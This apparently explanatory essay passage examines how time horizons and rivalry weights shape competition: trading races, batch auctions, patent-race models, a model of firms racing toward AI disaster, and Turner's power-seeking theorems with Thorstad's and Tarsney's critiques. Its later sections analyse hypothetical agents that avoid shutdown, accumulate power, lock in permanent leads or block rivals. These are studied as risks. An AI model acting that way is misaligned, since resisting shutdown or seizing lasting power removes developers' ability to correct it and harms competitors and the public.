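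None of these firms needs a rivalry weight above zero to compete on speed. A firm that wants only its own profit still has to be faster than the others, because a millisecond's advantage is worth nothing once everyone has it. Aldridge calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by investing in speed whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none did. In about 4% of races, small random delays inside the exchange's computers meant that the winner's message had arrived after the first loser's. Even so, six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, so a firm must keep spending to compete in races it will often lose.

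Profit still limits that spending, because firms that count their costs won't keep paying more for speed than the races return, which is a few billion dollars a year worldwide. An agent instructed to be the fastest trader would have no reason to stop at that limit. Companies also spend heavily on research races, whose prizes are much harder to estimate.

### How frequent batch auctions work

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed changing the rules of the exchange so that slightly faster firms would gain very little. Their "frequent batch auctions" work as follows:

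1. The exchange divides the day into short intervals, for example a tenth of a second.
2. During an interval, firms can submit, change or cancel orders. The exchange doesn't execute any of them yet.
3. At the end, it ranks the offers to buy from the highest down and the offers to sell from the lowest up, and finds the price at which supply meets demand.
4. Everyone who trades does so at that one price. If there are too many orders at exactly that price, the exchange divides the available shares among them in proportion to order size. Arrival time within the interval doesn't count.

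In the earlier example, a firm is offering a share at £10.00 when news raises its value to £10.05. The firm now has until the end of the interval to cancel its offer. A rival that is 10 millionths of a second faster benefits only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval, which happens about one time in ten thousand.

If the firm still fails to cancel, several rivals now bid for the share in the same auction. A bid of £10.01 loses to one of £10.02, so the rivals push the price up towards £10.05. Most of the 5 pence goes to the seller instead of the fastest buyer. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that eliminate latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade immediately, by 17%. They calculated this from data on an ordinary exchange, so it is a forecast of what batching could achieve.

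### Criticisms and adoption

*Libra* (2019), which proposes a different way of matching orders fairly, argues that batching requires long delays to make up for small differences in speed. If a slower trader is d behind, the interval lasts L, and traders in the same batch have equal chances, then the slower trader wins with probability

½ × (L − d) / L.

A trader with a 1-millisecond disadvantage has only a 25% chance of winning when the interval is 2 milliseconds. The chance rises to 45% at 10 milliseconds and 49.5% at 100 milliseconds, the interval that Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested, so the criticism applies mostly to very short intervals. The formula also assumes that winning is still worth something, but price competition within the batch is supposed to remove most of the prize.

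The delay itself is a more serious drawback. There are no trades between auctions, so news cannot affect prices until the next one. Aldridge points out that long intervals let prices go stale, while short ones bring back some of the sniping. In her simulations, batch auctions produced less total welfare than a conventional exchange. Other studies are more favourable to auctions. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) cites research that used data from Euronext, a European exchange, and concluded that auctions often outperform continuous trading. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) finds that neither system is best on every measure.

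Taiwan provides some of the best evidence from a real market. According to Aldridge, its stock exchange shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and overall market quality improved. In 2020 it switched to continuous trading. Shares in small and medium-sized companies then became easier to trade and their prices more efficient, while the prices of shares in the largest companies became only marginally more efficient. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. This is good evidence against making investors wait for seconds, but much weaker evidence about the proposed interval of a tenth of a second, since 5 seconds is fifty times as long.

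*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that the major exchanges had not adopted frequent batch auctions, though some had tested related ideas. In her September 2026 survey, Aldridge describes periodic auctions that Cboe Europe and Germany's Xetra run alongside continuous trading. The American exchange IEX instead delays all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. The European auctions are a poor test of frequent batch auctions because most don't set their own prices. In a 2019 review, the EU's markets regulator found that firms had tied 99.9% of their orders in these auctions to prices from elsewhere.

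Exchanges may also have little incentive to redesign the market. In a lecture summarised by the investment firm a16z crypto, Budish explains that modern exchanges make their money from selling data and speed rather than from trading fees, and how this affects that incentive. A redesign that made speed worthless would cut part of an exchange's income.

Trading firms remain rivals from one batch auction to the next, even when an auction closes every tenth of a second. Batching discourages profit-seeking firms from racing for speed because it removes most of what a small speed advantage can earn. An agent that scores itself on having the fastest connection would keep buying faster equipment, since its score doesn't depend on earnings. Splitting an AI agent's mandate into periods could fail in the same way if the agent still cares about its position after each period ends.

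## Economic races with and without a finishing line

In the trading speed race, winning one contest gives a firm no head start in the next. Research is often different, because the company that makes one discovery first may also be closest to the next. Economists have modelled both research races that end with a discovery and research races that never end. The firms in these models mostly want profit for themselves, so comparing the models gives some idea of how removing the endpoint changes a race when neither side is spiteful.

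### A race to a finishing line

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied contests such as patent races, in which the first of two players to reach the finishing line wins a prize that they cannot share. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if the rival did not exist. If the rival affects the winner at all, it does so only in the first stage of the race.

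A small example shows how this can happen. Firms A and B take turns, and A goes first. On its turn, a firm can stay where it is, take one step at a cost of 2, or take two steps at a cost of 5. The prize is worth 10, and neither firm discounts the future. A firm with no rival would take single steps, since two of them cost 4 instead of 5.

Suppose both firms start three steps from the line:

1. A takes one step, which leaves it two steps away.
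2. B is three steps away and can't finish on this turn. If B moves closer, A can still finish on its next turn by taking two steps for 5.
3. B therefore cannot win, and any money it spent would be lost, so it stays where it is.
4. A takes two more single steps. It has spent 6, the same as it would have spent alone.

Now suppose both start four steps away. If A opens with a single step, B can jump from four steps to two, which puts A in the hopeless position that B was in before. So A opens with a double step, B gives up, and A finishes with two single steps. A has spent 9, compared with 8 if it had been alone, and the extra 1 comes from its first move.

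B gives up so early because of the finishing line. It has nothing to gain from being a close second, and there is no later race in which its progress would help. If a second race began from wherever the firms had stopped, B would have a reason to keep up.

According to Harris and Vickers, the winner depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient and efficient they are, and how far from the line they start. A rivalry weight would change the value of the prize. A firm with w = 1 counts the rival's 10 as its own loss, so winning rather than losing is worth 20 to it. It would be willing to start further from the line, but would still have no reason to spend anything after the race.

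In reality, laggards don't always give up. Doraszelski (2003) points to the race to sequence the human genome, in which the private company Celera Genomics started as the underdog but completed a draft in 2000 and beat the Human Genome Project. He argues that existing models of research races could not explain this. The example above also leaves out luck. A firm that is behind has less reason to quit if it might still make a breakthrough.

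Laboratory evidence on these races is mixed. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had pairs of participants race towards a fixed amount of knowledge, choosing no effort, low effort or high effort in each round. In theory, a participant who is two or more points behind should stop investing and let the leader continue at low effort, while participants who are level should both choose high effort. On average, people tried hardest when level, less hard when ahead and least hard when behind, roughly as the theory predicts. But they wasted money in races where one side started ahead, although the theory predicts no waste in those races. Kassab and Xie also describe an earlier experiment by Zizzo (2002), in which leaders did not invest more than followers.

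They also describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose to do their research together. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate at first, but stopped as they approached the finishing line. This looks like a deadline effect, although the endpoint was an event rather than a date.

### Hörner's perpetual race

Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, modelled two firms that innovate repeatedly with no finishing line. He describes the state of the competition with a single number, how many more innovations one firm has introduced than the other. Each firm chooses how much effort to make. Effort raises its chance of innovating but doesn't guarantee it, so the gap depends partly on luck.

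Hörner then looks for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's effort depends only on the current gap and neither firm could do better at any gap by changing its plan. A firm that is two ahead makes the same effort whether it took the lead last week or ten years ago.

It would be natural to expect both firms to try hardest when they are level, because the next innovation decides who leads. Hörner found that this is not true in general. Firms invest in two situations:

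- When a firm is sufficiently ahead, it invests to outstrip its rival and secure a lasting lead.
- When a firm is behind, it invests to regain the lead, and to stop the gap from growing until the rival outstrips it.

The leader's behaviour is more surprising. A firm that is two ahead already has the benefits of leading, so a third innovation may add little to this year's profit. But it could put the rival so far behind that catching up is no longer worth the cost, which would keep the leader safe for a long time. In the race to a finishing line, A slowed to single steps once B had no chance, whereas a leader in Hörner's race may have its strongest reason to push on when it is comfortably ahead. The comparison isn't perfect, because luck also affects Hörner's firms, but the leader's reasoning depends on a long future and doesn't require ill will towards the rival.

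*Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019) builds a similar idea into a model of economic growth. A follower one step behind can innovate as cheaply as the leader, but a follower two steps behind faces such high costs that it gives up. The rules of the race set no endpoint, so the leader creates one by innovating until it is two steps ahead, after which both firms stop. The paper calls this an "endpoint strategy".

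The paper also uses data on American firms that led one of ten research-intensive industries at some time between 1962 and 2018. Leaders' research effort rose with their advantage at first. Once a firm had a clear lead, such as a market share above 50% or at least ten years in front, its effort fell as the advantage grew. This fits the model, but it is only a correlation. A dominant firm might also cut research because its technology is mature and the easy improvements are gone.

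An open-ended rivalry may therefore calm down eventually. The concern is that, for an agent told to "stay ahead", the fastest way to secure a lead may be to stop anyone else from competing.

### Why the last period differs

Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, asks whether the leader or the follower tries harder, and how the answer changes when the game is about to end. An earlier title was "Races for Relative Position, Ending and Endless". The paper is an unpublished, unfinished draft that Rasmusen abandoned because he thought too many similar papers were coming out. The argument is still useful, as long as one treats it as a draft.

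In the model, a player can be ahead, level or behind, and effort improves the chance of moving up or staying up. The two players divide a fixed benefit each period, so one player's gain in benefit is the other's loss, though each player's own effort is also deducted from their payoff.

Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose that being ahead is worth 5 more than being level, and being level is worth 5 more than being behind, before subtracting what players spend on effort. Suppose also that in the last period, players who are level spend 3 each, while a leader and a follower spend 1 each. Players who are level spend more because each could gain the lead or fall behind, so more is at stake.

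In the last period, the leader is trying to keep 5 and the follower is trying to gain 5, so they make the same effort. One period earlier, the leader has more at stake:

| | Benefit at stake | Effect on next period's effort | Total at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader who stays ahead | 5 | saves 2 | 7 |
| Follower who catches up | 5 | costs 2 more | 3 |

A leader who stays ahead avoids an intense fight between equals in the next period, while a follower who catches up has to take part in it. The leader therefore tries harder in the second-to-last period. This incentive is absent in the last period because there is no later fight to avoid.

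Rasmusen claims that the leader also tries harder in every earlier period, but the proof relies on a step that he marks as crucial and flawed. His proof for the second-to-last period doesn't use that step, so the contrast between the last two periods is better supported than the claim about long games.

The draft also separates the end of the competition from the end of its rewards. Rasmusen gives the players a final reward that depends on who is ahead when the game stops. If the lead freezes and continues to yield 1 a period, this reward is worth δ/(1 − δ) to the leader, or 99 when δ = 0.99. If the lead yields a reward only once more, it is worth 1. If a company tells its agent to be ahead on 31 December, and whoever is ahead that day keeps the market for years, the date is not much of an endpoint, because the last day would be the most valuable one to win.

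Rasmusen considered the endless version less interesting because it has too many equilibria. When players are patient enough, the threat of a long and severe punishment can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour, including cooperation in many repeated games. Hörner avoids this problem by considering only strategies that depend on the current gap, so his firms cannot punish each other for past behaviour. This makes his predictions more precise, but real firms and AI agents can remember what their rivals did long ago.

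The two models also differ on when players try hardest. Rasmusen's players try hardest when they are level, and he expected this to hold with more than three positions. In his three-position model, however, a leader who innovates again only keeps its existing lead. Hörner's leader tries to get so far ahead that the follower gives up, which is impossible in Rasmusen's model.

### A laboratory test of perpetual races

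In *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) ran a laboratory experiment in which people competed in a research and development (R&D) race with several prizes and no fixed end. According to Kassab and Xie, the experiment drew on Hörner's model and two others. Small changes in the theory's parameters determined whether it predicted that competition would start at all, and whether competition would last or give way to entrenched leadership, where one firm stays in front and total research falls.

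The participants' behaviour depended much less on these details than the theory predicts. In most treatments, the races drifted towards entrenched leadership. This supports the idea that a race without a finishing line can settle into a stable pattern, but gives little support to precise predictions about when this happens.

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), the working-paper version, also report that investment was highest when the rivals were close. They conclude that rivalry concerns had little to do with this, and explain it with a model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes, less often when a mistake would lose them more. So people who invest most when their rivals are close need not have a high rivalry weight.

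Participants also knew that the laboratory session had to end the same day, so they may have treated an indefinite race as a fairly short one. If so, the experiment understates the effect of a truly long horizon.

### What a lead is worth

How much a missing endpoint matters depends on how long leads last. Suppose the player ahead receives 1 each period and the player behind receives nothing. After each period, the lead changes hands with probability s. The discount factor, δ, is 0.99.

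Let D be the value of being ahead rather than behind. With one period left, D is 1. With more periods left, the leader gets 1 now, plus whatever remains of the advantage in the next period. The players keep their positions with probability 1 − s and swap them with probability s, so on average a fraction 1 − 2s of the advantage remains, and discounting reduces it a little more. With T periods left,

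D = 1 + x + x² + … + x^(T−1) = (1 − x^T)/(1 − x), where x = δ(1 − 2s).

If the game never ends, x^T shrinks to zero and D is 1/(1 − x).

| Chance that the lead changes hands | One period left | Five periods left | No end |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 1 | 4.9 | 100 |
| s = 0.05 | 1 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| s = 0.25 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| s = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the endpoint raises the value of a lead most when leads tend to last. When s = 0.05, a lead lasts 20 periods on average, and going from one period to an endless game makes it about nine times as valuable. The same change only doubles a lead's value when s = 0.25, because a lead then lasts four periods on average. An agent in this second market would value a lead about the same whether its task lasted five periods or forever.

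Under a relative objective with rivalry weight w, an agent loses w in each period it is behind, because its rival is then earning 1. This multiplies every number in the table by 1 + w, so going from w = 0 to w = 1 doubles the value of a lead. Removing the endpoint has about the same effect when s = 0.25, but a far larger one when leads are permanent.

Real industries differ a great deal in s. Piazza and Zheng say that James Watt's 1769 patent on a part of the steam engine kept his rivals' improved engines off the market until 1804. At the other extreme, *The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2015) models firms that invest in cheaper production and repeatedly leapfrog each other, so each is the low-cost firm only temporarily. Rasmusen describes a 1985 model by Jennifer Reinganum in which today's leader has no advantage in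 the race for the next patent. The leader spends less on research than its challengers, partly because a new discovery would replace profits it already earns.

The calculation treats s as fixed, but an agent might be able to change it. In the endless game with s = 0.05, somebody is always ahead, so the two players' totals add up to 100. With a gap of 9.2, the leader can expect about 54.6 and the follower about 45.4. If the leader could make its lead permanent, it would get all 100, a gain of 45.4, which is almost five times the gap. With five periods left, a permanent lead would add only about 0.44, and with one period left it would add nothing.

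Where leads are short, the endpoint matters little unless a lead can be made permanent. With s = 0.25, an ordinary lead is worth only about 2 in an endless game, but making it permanent would be worth 49 to the leader, and the follower would lose the same amount. Both therefore have a strong reason to fight over anything that could settle the rivalry for good, which resembles the two situations in which Hörner's firms invest. An agent in a fast-changing market may look harmless until it finds a way to lock in a lead, and then behave very differently.

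### Racing to ruin

Unlike the races described so far, which threaten only the losers, the race in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, August 2026) is between two firms developing a technology that could destroy them both. The paper opens with remarks by Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Both favoured pausing AI development if every competitor did too, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The players in the model are firms, and they could also represent countries, but they are not AI agents.

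Each firm advances its technology at a constant speed until it decides to stop, and it cannot restart. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk disappears only when both firms have stopped, and they then keep earning from the technology they have built. Each firm cares only about its own profit, so w = 0, and the horizon is infinite.

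Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium then goes beyond a certain level of technology. This ceiling is the point at which a firm would stop if it assumed that its rival's technology had frozen at its current level. The reasoning goes like this:

1. If A stops at the ceiling, B sees it at once.
2. B's rival really is frozen now, and further progress is no longer worth the risk, so B stops too.
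3. A knows that its own stop will end the danger. Continuing would be worse for A even if B stood still, so A stops.

There is also a floor, since no equilibrium stops earlier than a monopolist would. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the prize grows with a firm's technology at rate β, and γ measures how strongly its share of the prize depends on being ahead. The risk starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ. The ceiling is then

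(1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀),

or zero if this is negative. With β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, it is about 1.0 when the firms split the prize evenly whatever they do (γ = 0). At γ = 1 it rises to about 3.5, while the monopolist's stopping point is about 1.9. Competition lets the firms go much further, but they still stop, although nothing in the game's rules tells them to.

The result depends on the risk eventually outweighing the gain from progress. If the risk stays constant and low enough, the formula no longer applies and the ceiling is infinite. The result also depends on the assumption that firms cannot restart. Fudenberg and Koh justify this by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure, but a company that pauses a training run and keeps its staff and computers could resume within days, so its rival would have less reason to treat a stop as final.

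A rivalry weight would weaken a firm's incentive to stop. Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse firms with relative objectives, and their proof may not cover them, but one can repeat the frozen-rival calculation with each firm scored on its own profit minus w times its rival's. With the numbers above and γ = 1, the stopping point moves from 3.5 to about 5.9 at w = 0.5 and 10.3 at w = 0.9. At w = 1 there is no stopping point. A firm that is level with its rival then scores zero both before and after the disaster, so it has nothing to lose. If it is behind, the disaster improves its score.

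Slow detection can keep both firms racing forever, even when w = 0. Suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The firm that stops first loses profit as its rival pulls ahead, and it remains exposed to the disaster until the rival notices and stops too. If the delay is long enough on average, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and the disaster is certain. This is the worst equilibrium, and there are still others in which both firms stop.

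If detection is fast enough and profits meet one further condition, the firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium. They may still go past the ceiling, because each wants the other to stop first, as bidders do in a dollar auction. On average, they overshoot by at most an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh allow each firm to suspect that its rival will never stop under any circumstances. If that suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is weak, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of suspicion, stopping at once and racing to disaster can both be equilibria, and detecting slightly faster that a rival has stopped can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is faster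 still.

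## How the length of the horizon changes the value of power

Firms in economic races all have rivals, so it is hard to tell how much of their effort is due to a long horizon alone. The horizon's effect is easier to see in an agent that plans without a rival. If its behaviour changes when its horizon gets longer, the longer horizon must be the cause.

### One outcome now or the best of three later

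Suppose an agent can take one outcome now, or move to a point where it can pick the best of three other outcomes one step later. Each outcome's value to the agent is a random number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The move gives no reward, and the agent discounts the later outcome by a factor of δ.

The agent waits if δ times the value of the best of the three outcomes exceeds the value of the outcome available now. Each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the best of three averages 0.75, and waiting is worth 0.75δ on average. The chance that the outcome available now is worth less than a given amount equals that amount, so the agent waits in a fraction 0.75δ of cases, which is 75% at δ = 1 and 37.5% at δ = 0.5. If the episode ends before the agent can pick one of the three, it never waits.

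This agent waits because three outcomes are more likely than one to include something it wants, and because it will still be there to get it, not because it values choice for its own sake.

A fixed deadline has much the same effect as discounting. Suppose the agent receives the value of its chosen outcome in every period until a known endpoint after T periods, and doesn't discount. If it waits, it loses one period of that value, so it waits in 0.75 × (T − 1)/T of cases, which is none with one period, 37.5% with two and 67.5% with ten. A discount factor of 0.9, which describes a game that lasts ten rounds on average, also gives 67.5%. In this example, the agent therefore waits equally often whether it knows exactly when the game will end or only how long it will last on average.

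Building power usually takes more than one step. If the agent needs k steps before it can choose, it waits in a fraction 0.75δᵏ of cases.

| Steps before the agent can choose | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 67.5% | 74% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 26% | 68% | 75% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 27% | 75% |

An agent with δ = 0.9 will often take a one-step detour to gain options, but almost never a hundred-step one. Adding more options has little effect on this. The best of 99 outcomes averages 0.99, compared with 0.75 for the best of three, but an outcome delayed by one step is still worth at most δ. So an agent with δ = 0.5 takes the immediate outcome in at least half of cases, however many options it would gain by waiting.

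### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and each state gives a fixed reward whenever the agent is in it. A reward function lists these rewards, and an optimal policy is a plan that earns the largest discounted total.

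They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve the goals it might have. In symbols, it is the average over reward functions of

(1 − δ)/δ × (the most the agent can earn from this state onwards − the reward for being there now).

The fraction in front keeps the number finite when δ is close to 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state from which it can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3. The waiting point in the best-of-three example has a power of 3/4 at every discount factor, but a longer horizon makes the agent more willing to give up something now to get there.

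Turner and colleagues also needed a definition of "most reward functions" that doesn't depend on one way of sampling them. They take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the alternative.

One theorem holds at every discount factor, provided that the futures one action opens up include a copy of the futures the other opens up, with the same timing. Swapping the rewards then turns any goal that favours the smaller set of futures into one that favours the larger set, so at least as many goals favour the larger set as the smaller one. The tendency to keep options open can be quite benign. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

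This theorem doesn't cover the best-of-three example, because the single outcome is available a step sooner than the other three and so has no exact copy among them. That is why the agent can wait in fewer than half of cases when δ is low.

As δ approaches 1, the delay stops mattering and the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so the number of places it can settle in is what counts. Shutdown is one such place, but an agent that enters it can't reach the others, so most reward functions favour avoiding it as long as there are at least two other places to settle. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, strengthens "at least half" to at least three-quarters for a small environment with shutdown and three other places to settle. This matches the 75% in the example, where each of the four outcomes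 is equally likely to be the best.

The share can be much higher in a larger environment. In Pac-Man, ghosts can kill the player at once, but a player who survives can reach thousands of other final positions. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately. Nearly all of the reward functions being counted are unrelated to Pac-Man's actual score.

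At the other extreme, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a blog post that Turner later replaced, notes that an agent with δ = 0 has no such tendency if the environment contains no chance events and every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution. The agent moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward. In the best-of-three example, the share falls to zero instead of 50% only because the waiting step gives no reward. If that step had a random reward too, and the agent then kept collecting its chosen outcome, it would wait in a share 0.5 + 0.25δ of cases, which rises from 50% to 75% as the horizon lengthens. The effect of the horizon therefore depends on how much reward the agent has to give up while it gains power.

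The theorems concern shutdown that the agent can avoid, as Omohundro's chess robot could by resisting its owner. If an agent will be shut down unless it acts, most reward functions at δ = 1 favour acting, however complicated the necessary steps are. An agent has no such reason to resist a fixed deadline, which arrives whatever it does. But an agent that can postpone the endpoint, as the boat-race agent could by never crossing the finishing line, does have a reason to avoid it.

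Turner and colleagues prove their results only for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and they say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also show that seeking power can be suboptimal for most reward functions. In one small environment, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. The agent can usually reach its favourite destination by either route, and going through the more powerful state then takes longer.

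In a note since added to the top of a post by Jacob Stavrianos, whom he supervised, Turner calls it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. Reward changes a neural network during training, but the trained network need not pursue reward at all. The theorems therefore apply to agents that pursue a fixed goal over a long horizon, and they don't show whether training produces such agents.

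### Thorstad's objections

In the 2026 version of his paper, Thorstad argues that even for such agents, the theorems show only a tendency to avoid shutdown, whereas people worry that AI agents will take enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with δ near 1 will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. Power in their sense is only the ability to achieve goals, which would also be useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

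Thorstad is right that a theorem about shutdown does not show that agents will seek conquest. But developers rely on being able to switch off an agent whose goal turns out to be slightly wrong, so a tendency to avoid shutdown would be a problem even in an agent with modest ambitions.

His next objection is to predicting what agents will do by counting states. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, doing something like counting sheep in each. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction is correct, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, then counting states was also a bad way to predict what agents do about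 shutdown.

The best-of-three example has the same weakness. Suppose δ = 1 and the agent can have any of nine harmless outcomes now instead of one. If it values all nine independently, its favourite of the twelve outcomes is among the later three only 25% of the time. If it values the nine identically, they count as one outcome and the share returns to 75%. The percentages depend on which outcomes the agent regards as different, so they aren't forecasts. A defender of the theorems could plausibly reply that a running agent has access to more varied futures than one that has been switched off, but this is a claim about the world and about what agents value, and the proofs don't establish it.

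Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do by shuffling its values. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him prefer to rob her, but he could not easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an agent that has learned to prefer shutdown to harming people isn't dangerous just because most rearrangements of its values would make it so.

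Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argue that it may still be hard to avoid reward functions that encourage harmful power-seeking. How hard it is depends on training, which they do not model.

The objection has less force when the agent has a known competitive goal. If a company tells its agent to "stay ahead of our competitors", we can see without any shuffling that being switched off would usually make the task harder. Whether the agent would resist being switched off depends on its other values and on whether it is myopic.

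### When an observer can predict power-seeking

Tarsney, responding to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, agrees that the theorems rest on narrow assumptions. In his own decision trees, which don't use discounted rewards, what matters is the set of lotteries an agent can bring about. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might for an agent with more money or computing power, the agent is practically certain to choose the larger set, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery, which a surviving agent could roughly reproduce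 by doing nothing. Free information also fits, since the agent can always ignore it.

Most real choices involve trade-offs instead. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can rule one out and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the expected value of each option for two agents.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
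|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | **1** | 0.83 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 0.33 | **0.5** |

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goals often can't rank the agent's options by power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can avoid this problem.

The problem matters less for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because agents would want it whether they were easy or hard to please. But if future agents live in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things they value, Tarsney expects the theory to be relatively uninformative about their behaviour. A long horizon probably matters most for near-absolute power, because an agent would need many steps to get it and would gain nothing if it stopped counting results before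 then.

Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power. He argues that if an observer knows nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so on balance it may still lean towards power. Thorstad would answer that we do know something, because developers train these agents. They disagree less than this suggests, since Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real agents will be random, and he thinks it is unclear whether training out undesirable tendencies will be hard. He adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. That seems right, although his theorems don't show that the chance is that high.

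### Adding a second agent

Other people barely appear in any of these models, but when they are included, an agent's power depends on how they act. Stavrianos extends Turner's definition to a game in which each player privately learns their goal and all players then act at the same time. A player's power is the best score they could expect against the other players' fixed strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have.

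Rock-paper-scissors is an example, with a win scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. If both players always choose rock, they always tie, but either could win every time by switching to paper if the other kept choosing rock. Each has a power of 1, so the total is 2. If both choose at random with equal probabilities, neither can gain by switching, and total power is 0.

Stavrianos proves that in every constant-sum game, where the players' scores always add up to the same number, c, the players' total power is at least c. It equals c only when everyone is already playing a best response to everyone else. A player's power is at least the score they get, and any excess is an opportunity they are missing. Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because each could exploit the other's mistakes. As they improve, those opportunities disappear, and one player can then gain power only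 if the other loses it. Stavrianos calls this "power-scarcity". His game has a single round, so the scarcity doesn't depend on a long future.

Agents with purely relative objectives are always in this situation. If one earns x and the other earns y, and both have w = 1, their scores are x − y and y − x, which add up to zero in any task. With a lower w, they still have some common interest, because their scores add up to (1 − w)(x + y) and both can gain if x + y grows.

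Power isn't scarce in every group. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and they are so meek that each would go along with a different suggestion from any of the others. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to each other.

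A long horizon can bring agents into conflict even if neither has a relative objective. In a maze, an agent that looks one step ahead has little reason to prefer one junction to another, but a far-sighted agent seeks the centre because it can reach every part of the maze quickly from there. Two far-sighted agents are therefore more likely to seek the same place.

The best-of-three example shows roughly how large each effect is. Suppose two agents can both reach the three outcomes and value them in the same way, but can't share them. Whoever arrives first takes the best, worth 0.75 on average, and the other takes the second best, worth 0.5. Arriving first is worth 0.25δ to an agent with w = 0 and 0.25δ(1 + w) to a competitive one. A purely relative objective therefore doubles the value of arriving first, as it does with a lead in an economic race. If the episode ends before anyone can pick,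 arriving first is worth nothing to either kind of agent.

Rivalry also gives an agent a reason to do harm that doesn't depend on future moves. Suppose it has one move left. It can collect an outcome for itself while its rival collects another, or give up its own outcome to block the rival's. If both values are random numbers between 0 and 1, and w is the weight the agent puts on its rival's loss relative to its own gain, it prefers blocking with probability w/2. An agent with w = 1 therefore blocks half the time, and one with w = 0 never does. A deadline would stop either agent from building up options, but it would not remove the rivalrous agent's reason to block.

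## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a known or uncertain end

Having no endpoint gives firms more to compete for in an economic race, where a lead is valuable in itself, but it can give both sides in a repeated prisoner's dilemma a reason to cooperate.

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives their points, with A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
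|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does, 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. In a single round, both therefore defect and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each. For two competing firms, defecting might mean starting a price war. Cooperation here only means restraint towards the other player, and it can be bad for everyone else, as when two firms form a cartel to keep their prices high.

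### When both players know the last round

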